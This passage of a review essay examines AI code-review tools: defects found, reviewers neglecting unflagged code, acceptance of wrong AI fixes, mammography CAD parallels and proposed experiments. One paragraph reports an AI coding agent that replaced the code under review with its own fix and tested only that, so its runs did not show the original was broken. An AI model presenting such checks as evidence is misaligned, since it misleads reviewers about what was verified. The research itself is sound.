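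The AI also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written. The researchers inspected 292 of these and felt able to judge 269:

| The AI's extra comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Wrong or irrelevant | 68 | 25% |
| Too general to act on | 86 | 32% |

One of the meaningful AI comments caught a bug that the human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites. The new code was supposed to shorten two lists of website names, one for renewed certificates and one for failed renewals, if either became too long. Because of a copying mistake, a long list of failures would overwrite the list of successes.

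Extrapolating from the sample gives roughly 470 meaningful AI comments that no person had made, even if all the comments the researchers couldn't judge were worthless. The human reviewers made about as many recommendations, 447. These counts don't show that the AI doubled the value of the reviews, because "meaningful" only means that a developer should consider the comment, and the researchers did not rate how serious the problems were. The researchers were also outsiders to the projects, and the projects' own developers might have found fewer of the comments meaningful.

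The AI's limited view of each project does not seem to explain why the two sets of comments overlap so little. Crupi and colleagues repeated the test with much more context, including the description of the pull request, every file it changed and many related files. Full matches fell from 10% to 4%, and the share of pull requests in which the AI found nothing to criticise rose from 4% to 56%. Newer models may make better use of long inputs than this one did.

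No reviewer in this study saw the AI comments before writing their own. The results therefore show how much a person and an AI could find working independently, and a reviewer who reads the AI comments first may find less than that combined total. Crupi and colleagues also expect AI reviews to take up more of reviewers' time, though they think better code may justify the extra time. Since 43% of the extra comments were meaningful, checking a comment would have to take less than 43% of the time a reviewer needs to find an issue alone for the comments to be the faster way to find issues.

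### The missing evidence on serious defects

The case for this view rests on the older OpenAI experiments and on studies that measure something other than defects found. The strongest support would be an experiment in which AI comments led developers to find more serious defects in code. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available, although researchers are publishing on the subject so quickly that one could easily have been missed.

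*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of an AI assistant. One presented a review at the start, and the other responded when asked. Developers generally preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preferring it doesn't mean they caught more bugs, especially since the GPT-4 drafts in Tufano and colleagues' experiment mostly added low-severity issues.

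Another measure is whether a comment leads to a change in the code. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), a survey, summarises a study at Mozilla and Ubisoft in which reviewers decided which comments from a GPT-4-based tool to accept. The accepted comments led to revisions as often as comments by people did. This is encouraging for the accepted comments, but it doesn't account for the time reviewers spent on the ones they rejected.

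Without that selection, AI suggestions do much worse. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by human reviewers. At that rate, people probably have to read several AI suggestions for each one they use. The adopted AI suggestions also came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. Developers may ignore a correct suggestion because it is too minor, so the adoption rate doesn't measure precision.

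Whether AI comments leave reviewers more time for difficult questions depends on how much code there is to review. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reported that AI-assisted programming adds to their reviewing work, partly because pull requests are larger and more numerous. The paper mentions a mid-sized company where management ordered teams to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose just as much, and AI reviews largely replaced human ones.

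## Do reviewers neglect code the AI did not flag?

Reviewers neglect unflagged code if they find fewer of its defects than they would have found with no AI comments on the page. To measure this, an experimenter has to look at the same defects in both conditions:

neglect = share of unflagged defects found without AI comments − share of the same defects found with them

Suppose six out of ten reviewers catch the bug at line 22 of the library program without AI comments, but only four out of ten catch it when the AI has commented on lines 6 and 9. Neglect is then 20 percentage points, however many reviewers confirm the bug at line 9. Comparing flagged with unflagged defects only within the group that has AI comments is not enough to measure neglect. That group will find more of the flagged defects because the comments point to them, and the defects an AI misses may also be harder for people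 to find.

Tufano and colleagues' totals allow a rough estimate of neglect. Their GPT-4 draft reviews identified 42% of the seeded defects, and the final reviews typically contained 50%. If reviewers kept every correct comment, they found only about 14% of the defects that GPT-4 had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Developers without AI also found 50% of all the defects. If they caught, for example, 70% of the defects that GPT-4 flagged, they caught about 36% of the rest, and neglect would be the difference between 36% and 14%, or 22 percentage points. Neglect would be zero only if developers without AI had caught everything GPT-4 caught, which is unlikely.

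This estimate mixes averages with medians, and the experiment was small. The true share of defects found in reviews that started from a GPT-4 draft could plausibly be as high as two thirds. In that case, reviewers found about 43% of the defects GPT-4 missed and may not have neglected anything.

### One visible comment from a colleague

The closest controlled test in code review predates AI reviewers of this kind and used a comment that appeared to come from a person. Spadini and colleagues had 85 developers each review one of two small Java changes online. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. The researchers asked the developers to find as many bugs as possible in as little time as possible, and to ignore style and design. About half of the developers saw a comment, written by the researchers but attributed to an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the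 two bugs of the same type. The researchers then counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

In the first change, the comment warned that the program could crash if a method received a missing value. Reviewers rarely check for this, because they expect other parts of the program to prevent it. In the second change, the comment was about a mistake in handling an unusual case, a kind of mistake reviewers normally look for.

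| Bug that no comment pointed out | Found with the comment visible | Found with the comment hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: same type (missing value) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Change 1: other type (wrong result) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Change 2: same type (unusual case) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Change 2: other type (missing value) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

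Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Developers who saw the comment were about five times as likely to find the second missing-value bug. Spadini and colleagues write that they were 12 times more likely, but that figure is the increase in the odds. Developers who missed this bug without the comment often said that they don't usually check for missing values, so the researchers conclude that the comment served as a reminder.

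Developers found a larger share of the two bugs without a comment when the review comment was visible than when it was hidden. They found 64% versus 47% in the first change, and 52% versus 48% in the second.

We can be less sure that the comment did not harm the search for other types of bug. In both changes, a smaller share of developers found the other type when they had the comment. Across the two changes, 27 of 43 developers found it with the comment and 30 of 42 without, a difference of about 9 percentage points. The 95% range runs from nearly 30 points lower with the comment to about 11 points higher. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would at most have revealed a trivial effect. That is plausible for the second change, but a fall from 82% to 67%, as in the first, would matter to a team if it were real. The experiment did not detect a fall, but it cannot rule one out.

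The researchers also considered whether their participants might be immune to availability bias. After the code review, they flashed words containing the letter T for 150 milliseconds each, then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% of participants leaned towards T, which the researchers took as a sign of the bias. No group answered the questions without seeing the words first, so some people may have favoured T anyway. Even if about 70% did have the bias, people who misjudge how common a letter is won't necessarily overlook bugs.

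### Why a full AI review might have a different effect

A single comment made reviewers better at finding one type of unflagged bug. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, however, reviewers commented on fewer distinct lines when they started from a GPT-4 draft. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

One difference is the number of comments. A single comment takes a minute or two to read, while the GPT-4 drafts raised almost nine issues on average. Nine comments spread over a short program also look like a complete inspection, which one comment does not. They may also be less effective at reminding reviewers to look for similar problems, since a reviewer who has just read about nine different problems has no particular reason to look for more of any one type.

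The apparent source of the comments also differed. A colleague who leaves one comment may have stopped reading there, but a reviewer is more likely to assume that an AI has gone through every line, so automation bias could be stronger.

Spadini and colleagues' participants had to write their own review, while Tufano and colleagues' participants could just correct a draft that already looked finished.

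No experiment seems to have varied these three things one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. The two results may not conflict. Spadini and colleagues counted bugs found, while the evidence of narrowing comes mainly from where reviewers commented, and reviewers can comment on fewer different lines without missing additional serious bugs. Both experiments are also too small to rule out a moderate amount of neglect.

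### File order moves attention too

Reviewers spread their attention unevenly even without AI comments. GitHub and similar tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order affects which bugs reviewers catch. Its 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. For about half of the participants, the researchers renamed these two files so that they swapped places.

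One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other was a missing instruction that made the program overwrite the shipping cost for the UK. Of the participants, 52% found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of the participants didn't think a bug's position had affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not notice when a page's layout affects what they find.

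The same study covers 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

In real projects, it is harder to show that bugs slip through for this reason. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) checked whether each file in 330,343 pull requests was later part of a bug fix. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The gap is small, and only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison is partly between large changes and small ones. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on complicated code.

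For one of the two bugs in the earlier experiment, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. Rahman and colleagues also describe the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found, which misstates this result.

An AI comment near the end of a long change may lead a reviewer to read code they would otherwise have skimmed, so they might find more of the unflagged defects nearby. But if the AI comments mostly on early files, experimenters could mistake reviewers' ordinary neglect of later files for an effect of the comments. They can avoid this by comparing the same defects in the same positions, with and without AI comments.

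### What eye tracking has measured so far

No published study seems to have tracked reviewers' eye movements while they reviewed code with AI comments. In the closest study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, labels marked code as written by AI, not as checked or flagged by AI.

The 32 participants were software practitioners from 20 organisations. They reviewed only code written by people, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Each segment carried the label for only some participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without it.

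They measured total fixation time and saccade length. A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and total fixation time indicates how long a person spends on a piece of code. A saccade is the jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest careful reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants spent longer on segments labelled as AI-generated. Fixation time rose by about 5 seconds, or a third, for one six-line segment and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line segment. The label made little difference for very short pieces of code. The distance participants' eyes jumped between fixations barely changed, so the researchers conclude that they read labelled code for longer but not more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 participants said the labels had not changed how they reviewed.

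The label also highlighted the segment and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, so the additional time may not be due only to the idea that an AI wrote the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code.

The study shows that a marker changes how long people look at the marked code. It can't show whether they neglect the rest of the code, because it compares only segments that carried a label for some of the participants. The researchers inserted faults but did not score whether participants found them, so the study also can't show whether the longer reading helped.

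Two other recent projects are closely related. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 participants fixed bugs, rather than reviewing code, with help from either a colleague or GitHub Copilot. In *GAZEAIDE*, Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) present a free tool that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. If it is accurate enough, researchers could use it to study AI comments with many more people than can visit a laboratory.

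### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Medical researchers have tested much more directly whether people neglect what software did not flag. In breast screening, specialists examine X-ray images (mammograms) and decide whether to call a woman back for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of the image that might show cancer. Like an AI reviewer, it points to some places and leaves the decision to a person.

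An earlier British trial found that CAD made no significant difference to readers' overall accuracy, but CAD missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers respond to such misses. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore tested readers on 60 new cases. Thirty of them had cancer, and CAD had failed to mark 20 of those. Twenty readers saw the cases with the CAD marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table gives the share of readers' decisions that were to call the woman back.

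| Cancers | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| CAD marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| CAD marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

On images that computer-aided detection (CAD) left unmarked, readers with CAD caught fewer than half as many cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the images. Excluding those six, readers with CAD caught 33% of the cancers on unmarked images, compared with 54% for readers without it.

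These figures probably overstate the neglect. The researchers added the group without CAD only after seeing the first group's surprising results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with CAD also did 9 points worse on cancers that CAD had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, but missing marks can hardly explain it, so it suggests that this group was more reluctant to call women back in general. Subtracting 9 points from the original gaps leaves about 16 points of neglect for images with no marks and 4 points for images with marks in the wrong place. This correction may be too small, because correct marks should have helped the group with CAD. Lower qualifications don't explain the difference, since 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without.

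Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways CAD could lead a reader to miss an unmarked cancer. The reader may search less carefully because there are no marks, or may see something suspicious but decide it is harmless because CAD did not mark it. The second explanation would apply equally to code. A reviewer might pause at line 22 of the library program, wonder whether the limit belongs there, and move on because the AI had not flagged the line. An eye tracker would record a careful look, so gaze data alone could miss this form of neglect.

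Readers also seem to have been slow to notice how often CAD missed cancers. It had missed about a third of them in the earlier trial, which all the readers had taken part in, and two thirds in this one. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire about this. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

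### Later experiments on medical images

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that several later laboratory experiments also found that people miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them than when they have no CAD. In one of these experiments (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the area marked by CAD. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) found that inaccurate CAD increased both missed cancers and false alarms, although a strong warning about its mistakes reduced the problem.

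One possible cause is that a bright mark on an image draws the eye automatically. If that were the whole explanation, moving the advice off the image should remove the problem. Patterson and Kunar tested this with 152 non-experts, who saw a text message such as "Cancer Present" next to the mammogram instead of a mark on it. People still relied on CAD too much. This is relevant to code review because an AI comment is also text and doesn't cover the code it leaves unflagged.

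The experiment supports the view that both expectations about CAD and eye-catching marks matter, but it doesn't measure neglect as defined here. All four versions used CAD, so the experiment compared cancers with and without a correct message. It didn't compare working with CAD to working alone.

An eye-tracking study of bowel scans had more favourable results. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD drew readers to polyps (growths that can become cancerous) sooner, and that readers spent longer on the scans. The extra time makes it less likely that they were just rushing through the marks, but it doesn't rule out neglect of unmarked areas, because they may have spent much of it on the marked places.

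### How far the comparison with code holds

The medical results make it more plausible that reviewers neglect code the AI did not flag. They show that trained professionals can miss problems they would otherwise have caught, and that this may not show up in an average over all cases. But the effect may be much larger or smaller in code review.

An AI comment explains what is wrong, while a mark on a mammogram only gives a location. Spadini and colleagues' experiment suggests that an explanation can remind a reviewer to look for the same mistake elsewhere, which would offset some of the neglect. Reviewers can also run the program or its tests, which may reveal defects the AI did not flag.

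Other differences could make neglect worse in code. A reader of mammograms looks at four images of one patient and makes one main decision. A pull request can contain dozens of files and many unrelated defects, so a reviewer has more places to skip and must keep looking after finding one defect. Many reviewers are also in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Their answers shifted towards the AI estimate, and this effect was stronger under time pressure. The study measured anchoring on a number, not neglect of unmarked areas, but it suggests that busy reviewers may rely on AI comments more than study participants who set their own pace.

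Reviewers may neglect code most when the AI has flagged nothing, a case that the code review experiments discussed so far have hardly tested. In the mammography results, the gap between readers with and without CAD was much larger on images with no marks than on images marked in the wrong place, where it was 13 points, or about 4 after correction for differences between the groups. The wrongly marked images resemble a pull request where the AI has commented on some lines but missed a bug on another. If the AI makes no comments on a pull request, or assesses it as ready to approve, the closer comparison is to the unmarked images.

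## Do reviewers accept wrong comments and wrong fixes?

Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept 89% of the issues in their GPT-4 drafts. They may have trusted the AI too much, or those issues may have been worth keeping. We can't tell which from the acceptance rate, because it combines decisions about correct comments with decisions about wrong ones.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 AI comments, 80 of them correct, and each accepts 80. One accepts exactly the 80 correct comments. The other ignores the content and accepts 80% of everything, which comes to 64 correct comments and 16 wrong ones. To tell these reviewers apart, we have to sort their decisions into four cells:

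| | The comment or fix is right | The comment or fix is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | A defect gets fixed | Commission error, or "over-compliance" |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | A defect may stay in the code ("under-compliance") | The code avoids a useless or harmful change |

If *p* is the AI's precision, the cells combine as follows:

acceptance rate = *p* × (share of right comments accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong comments accepted)

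The gap between the two shares measures how well a reviewer distinguishes correct comments from wrong ones. It is 100 percentage points for the careful reviewer and zero for the careless one, although both accept 80% of comments. A comment and its fix also need separate scores, because an AI can identify a real bug but propose a faulty fix.

### Complex code and wrong revisions

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these cells, and presented it at FSE, a software engineering conference, in July 2026 (*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*). Each of the 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested fix, which the researchers call a revision.

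The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. They also considered whether the revision was correct. They expected complex code to leave reviewers more uncertain and mentally stretched, and so more inclined to accept whatever solution they were given.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. The researchers also did not find support for the idea that the effect of complexity depends on whether the revision appears to come from an AI, and they treat any such differences in their data as preliminary.

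The complexity result could have two explanations. Complex code may make it harder for reviewers to see that a revision is wrong, or it may make them more willing to accept any revision. Measuring how often they accept *correct* revisions would help distinguish the two. That rate should rise with complexity if reviewers become more willing to accept, and fall or stay level if they only become worse at judging.

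The finding on labels is evidence against a simple version of automation bias, in which people trust a fix because a machine produced it, but it doesn't show that labels make no difference. If equal numbers of participants saw each combination of complexity, label and correctness, about 96 people judged a wrong revision under each label. With around half of them accepting it, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates between labels would be about 14 percentage points either way. The margin would be about twice as wide when testing whether the label changes the effect of complexity. Opposite reactions could also cancel out, if some reviewers trust an AI more than a colleague and others trust it less.

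### What reviewers say about AI labels

Surveys suggest that many reviewers are suspicious of AI, at least when it wrote the code under review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Almost 65% reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests. 44% said they would block an AI pull request if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a human one.

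Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* were similarly wary of AI revisions that had passed all automated checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI revision than a human one without further explanation, while 21 were more willing.

Experiments on how people actually judge code give a less consistent picture:

- *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) had participants choose between two patches, then choose again after seeing labels that attributed them to a person or an AI. AI models had in fact written both. The researchers describe the result as a bias towards "the idea of human authorship".
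- *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found, as its title says, that reviewers' judgements depended on the author's seniority but not on whether the author had disclosed using AI.
- In an older study with 37 students, which *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises, participants accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine. The machine was a program-repair tool from before the era of language models.

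None of these studies tested AI *comments*, and people may well be more relaxed about an AI that criticises code than about one that writes it. In the seniority study, some participants also left no comments even on code with seeded bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. Other experiments of this type may have the same problem. People who make little effort in an experiment will probably accept more wrong fixes than they would at work, where they have to deal with the consequences.

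### Most AI suggestions go unused

In real projects, developers turn down most of what AI reviewers propose. The largest comparison is *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. About 114,000 of the conversations included a suggested fix. The study counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit changed the line to be closer to the suggested code than to the original, and that change remained in the merged code.

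| | AI agents | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted suggestions (calculated) | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Suggestions that concern a defect | 33,019 | 616 |
| Adopted among these | 16.7% | 53.7% |

Developers adopted AI suggestions at a low rate, but the agents made so many that developers adopted about as many from AI as from people. More than 73,000 AI suggestions were not adopted. Based on the adoption rates, developers adopted about 5,500 suggestions about defects from AI and 330 from people, although human reviewers often point out a defect without writing the fix.

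To learn why, the researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Someone applied a different fix | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary, or the code already handled the issue | 16.4% |
| Someone said they had fixed the issue, but no matching commit exists | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another style or approach | 10.2% |
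| Postponed | about 8.5% |
| Unclear | 1.0% |

Someone who doesn't adopt a suggestion may still have accepted the comment, since people who apply a different fix have usually agreed that there was a problem. About 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment, and we can't tell whether anyone considered those comments and disagreed or just scrolled past.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers had replied to 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments on specific code, or 9%. The researchers classified 297 of these replies by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest.

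Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments that received a reply, passed 7.3% on to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. In 58% of the rejections, or about a third of the comments with a reply, they considered the comment mistaken, redundant or outside the purpose of the pull request. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of a "critical" endless loop in code that loads a list page by page. The developer explained that the loop would stop because the server determines whether there is another page.

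The remaining rejected comments were technically valid but unwelcome. One developer turned down a request for error handling because the code was only a prototype. Rejecting such comments looks like under-compliance in terms of the four cells, but the developers may have been right.

These rates cover only the tenth of comments that developers replied to, which is not a typical sample. Developers may fix an obvious bug or ignore a silly comment without replying, and neither case appears in the data. The classification also leaned towards rejection, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or asked for a colleague's opinion. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, so today's figure may be higher.

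### Why low adoption doesn't rule out over-acceptance

The finding that developers reject most AI suggestions at work is compatible with the finding that people accept wrong fixes in experiments. The field studies report the acceptance rate for all suggestions, while over-compliance concerns only the wrong ones. If 30% of AI suggestions are wrong, an adoption rate of 16.6% could mean that developers accept none of the wrong ones, or that they accept as many as 55% of them and none of the correct ones.

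Both extremes are unlikely. If developers instead adopted 20% of the correct suggestions and about 9% of the wrong ones, the overall rate would again be 16.6%, and they would clearly be choosing with some care. Yet almost one in six adopted suggestions would be wrong, or about 2,300 faulty changes from the 88,011 suggestions in the larger study.

Neither field study can show how many wrong suggestions developers accepted. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* records whether the suggested code was adopted, but not whether it was correct. Lin and colleagues used developers' replies to decide which comments were invalid, so a false warning counts as a success if the developer believes it and thanks the AI.

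Participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment had to accept or reject a particular revision, while a developer at work can also leave an AI comment unanswered, so adoption can be low even when nobody has spotted a mistake. At work, the person responding is often the one who wrote the change and knows what the code is supposed to do. A reviewer seeing the code for the first time is less equipped to contradict the AI.

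Developers make some effort to filter AI comments for each other. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 56% of developers reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate comments, and 51% reported endorsing accurate ones. But 46% often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. People can also miss errors when they filter. The contractors who reviewed CriticGPT's output deleted some of its false claims but left others in place.

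### False objections and harmful edits

The harm from over-acceptance depends on how often the AI is wrong and what happens if someone follows its advice. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured both in November 2026. Six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs against written requirements. One of the prompts required the models to explain any objection and propose a fix, much as AI reviewers do on a pull request.

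With this prompt, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs that had passed independent tests. Many of these objections were justified, because the programs contained bugs that the tests had missed. After Farrag removed the programs with confirmed defects, including those that fail only at extreme numbers, the rate of false objections fell to 5.9%. The models missed less than 1% of the buggy programs.

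Even when a model makes few errors, a large share of its objections can be false if most of the code is correct. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy. On average, the models would flag 9.9 of them, but also 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about 35% of their objections would be false. With 30 buggy programs, the share falls to 12%. The same AI reviewer will therefore seem less reliable to a team that writes better code.

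Farrag also ran the proposed fixes. For buggy programs, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. Of 406 edits to programs that had passed the check, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. Excluding the programs that turned out to be defective, the figure is 28.9%. That is based on only 121 edits and could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. The other edits to correct programs passed, so accepting them would often have been unnecessary but harmless.

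By a rough estimate from these numbers, a reviewer who accepted everything for 100 programs with 10 bugs would get about 9.2 working fixes and break about 1.5 correct programs (28.9% of 5.3). Accepting everything would therefore do more good than harm here, if a new bug matters about as much as an old one. This may not hold for pull requests in large projects, which are much harder to review than short functions with clear requirements. The tests may also have missed some of the damage.

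An AI reviewer's own tests do not always support its objection. In a separate trial, Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent run code while reviewing 300 programs. The agent ran commands in 171 cases, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. A successful run therefore showed that the new code worked but did not show that the original code was broken.

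Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one AI agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the review, with no person checking the comments. The company reports that the AI reviewers raised legitimate issues, but the average score on a set of programming tasks did not change significantly. This suggests that valid comments bring little benefit if whoever acts on them introduces new mistakes.

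### Sensible deference or anchoring?

Following a wrong comment may not be a sign of bias if accepting every comment can do more good than harm. The economist Jason Collins makes a similar argument about AI advice in general in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), which examines two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022). The researchers asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class and showed them an AI's prediction for each student. Before the test, they told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the first experiment's test, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%.

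Workers with more time disagreed with the reversed predictions more often, and the researchers interpreted this as reduced anchoring. Collins objects that the researchers observed only disagreement. The workers may have started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to. Deferring is reasonable if you have just learned that the AI is right 85% of the time.

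In the second experiment, workers without AI did better than workers with it when the AI was wrong, which the researchers attributed to anchoring. Collins replies that anyone who gives an adviser any weight will do worse when the adviser is wrong. The workers with AI also did much better when it was right. The conditions that made them less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so overall performance hardly changed.

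Applied to code review, the argument depends on what it costs to check a comment. Let *c* be the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it is right, and *h* the harm from accepting it if it is wrong. If a check always reveals the truth, checking is worthwhile when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *h*

For example, suppose one fix in ten would break something and each breakage takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves six minutes of repair per fix on average, so it makes sense to accept a fix unchecked if checking it would take ten minutes. If each breakage takes two working days to repair, checking a fix saves time overall as long as it takes less than about an hour and a half.

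Singh and colleagues' main result fits this account. Complex code takes longer to check, so a sensible reviewer will check less of it and accept more wrong revisions. The result doesn't prove that their participants were sensible, because complex code may also contain more mistakes, or more serious ones, in which case it needs more checking.

The objection is weaker for code review than for predictions about students, because a reviewer can read line 6 of the library program and see that it won't crash, while nobody can look up whether a student will pass. A team also asks for a human review largely to get a second opinion, and it doesn't get one if the reviewer defers to the AI. Deferring saves the reviewer ten minutes but harms the library, which loses track of its borrowers' debts.

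*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Trusting the system can be reasonable if its judgement really is better, but overlooking an obvious error in a short fix is harder to defend.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

AI comments usually carry information, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. An experimenter would therefore have to control how informative the comments are and tell the reviewers the truth about it.

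An experiment could test whether reviewers defer sensibly to AI comments or are anchored by them. Every reviewer would see 20 AI comments on the same program, including a false warning about line 6. For one group, that warning would be the only wrong comment, making the AI 95% accurate. For another group, seven more comments would be wrong, making it 60% accurate. The experimenter would tell each group the correct figure and compare how many people accept the warning. Reviewers who defer sensibly should accept it less often in the 60% group. If the comments act as an anchor, the stated accuracy should make much less difference.

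A third group could see comments that a computer had picked at random from a list of common complaints and attached to random lines. If the reviewers know this, they have no reason to defer to the comments. If they still focus on those lines and complaints more than a group that sees no comments, that would be good evidence of anchoring.

| Change to the experiment | Sensible deference | Anchoring |
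|---|---|---|
| The AI is less accurate, and reviewers know it | Acceptance of the same wrong comment falls clearly | Acceptance changes little |
| Comments are random, and reviewers know it | No pull towards them | Some pull remains |
| Accepting a wrong fix costs the reviewer more | Reviewers check more and accept fewer wrong fixes | Smaller change |
| Checking takes less time | Reviewers check more and accept fewer wrong fixes | Smaller change |

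The experimenter should count correct comments that people reject as well as wrong ones they accept. Otherwise, a group that has become more suspicious of everything will seem to have better judgement. It would also help to ask reviewers without AI comments whether line 6 would crash, since some may think so without being misled by the AI.

Even clear evidence that reviewers are anchored might not settle whether this is a fault, because they could still be using their time well. Collins notes that some psychologists consider anchoring an efficient strategy for people with limited time, since starting from a rough answer and adjusting it saves effort.

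## How explanations, confidence cues and timing change reliance

A team can post the same AI comments before anyone opens the change or after the reviewer has finished, with or without severity labels and long explanations. One view is that these choices cause much of the over-reliance on AI comments. On this view, reviewers rely on the AI because most tools show them a finished-looking review when they know least about the code. If that is right, a team can reduce over-reliance by changing how its tools present comments, without waiting for better models or more careful colleagues.

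The mammography research gives some support to this view because a strong warning about the software's mistakes reduced the harm from them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta, which also show that a small change in display can affect review time. When a human reviewer at Meta comments on a change, an AI writes a fix that the change's author can apply. In the first trial, reviewers saw these fixes too, and reviews took about 5.5% longer. The team then collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens and found no slowdown in the second trial. Both trials used GPT-4o.

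The Meta trials measured time, however. Reducing over-reliance requires reviewers to reject more of the wrong comments while still accepting the correct ones, rather than just follow the AI less.

Developers don't seem to have found an easy remedy for over-reliance. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they named helpful strategies for every main challenge of AI review except this one. Researchers have few answers either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* notes that most tools rely on chat and that nobody knows whether chat suits reviewers best. It calls for experiments to test whether people verify AI output before acting on it.

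### A bare verdict, comments or a full explanation

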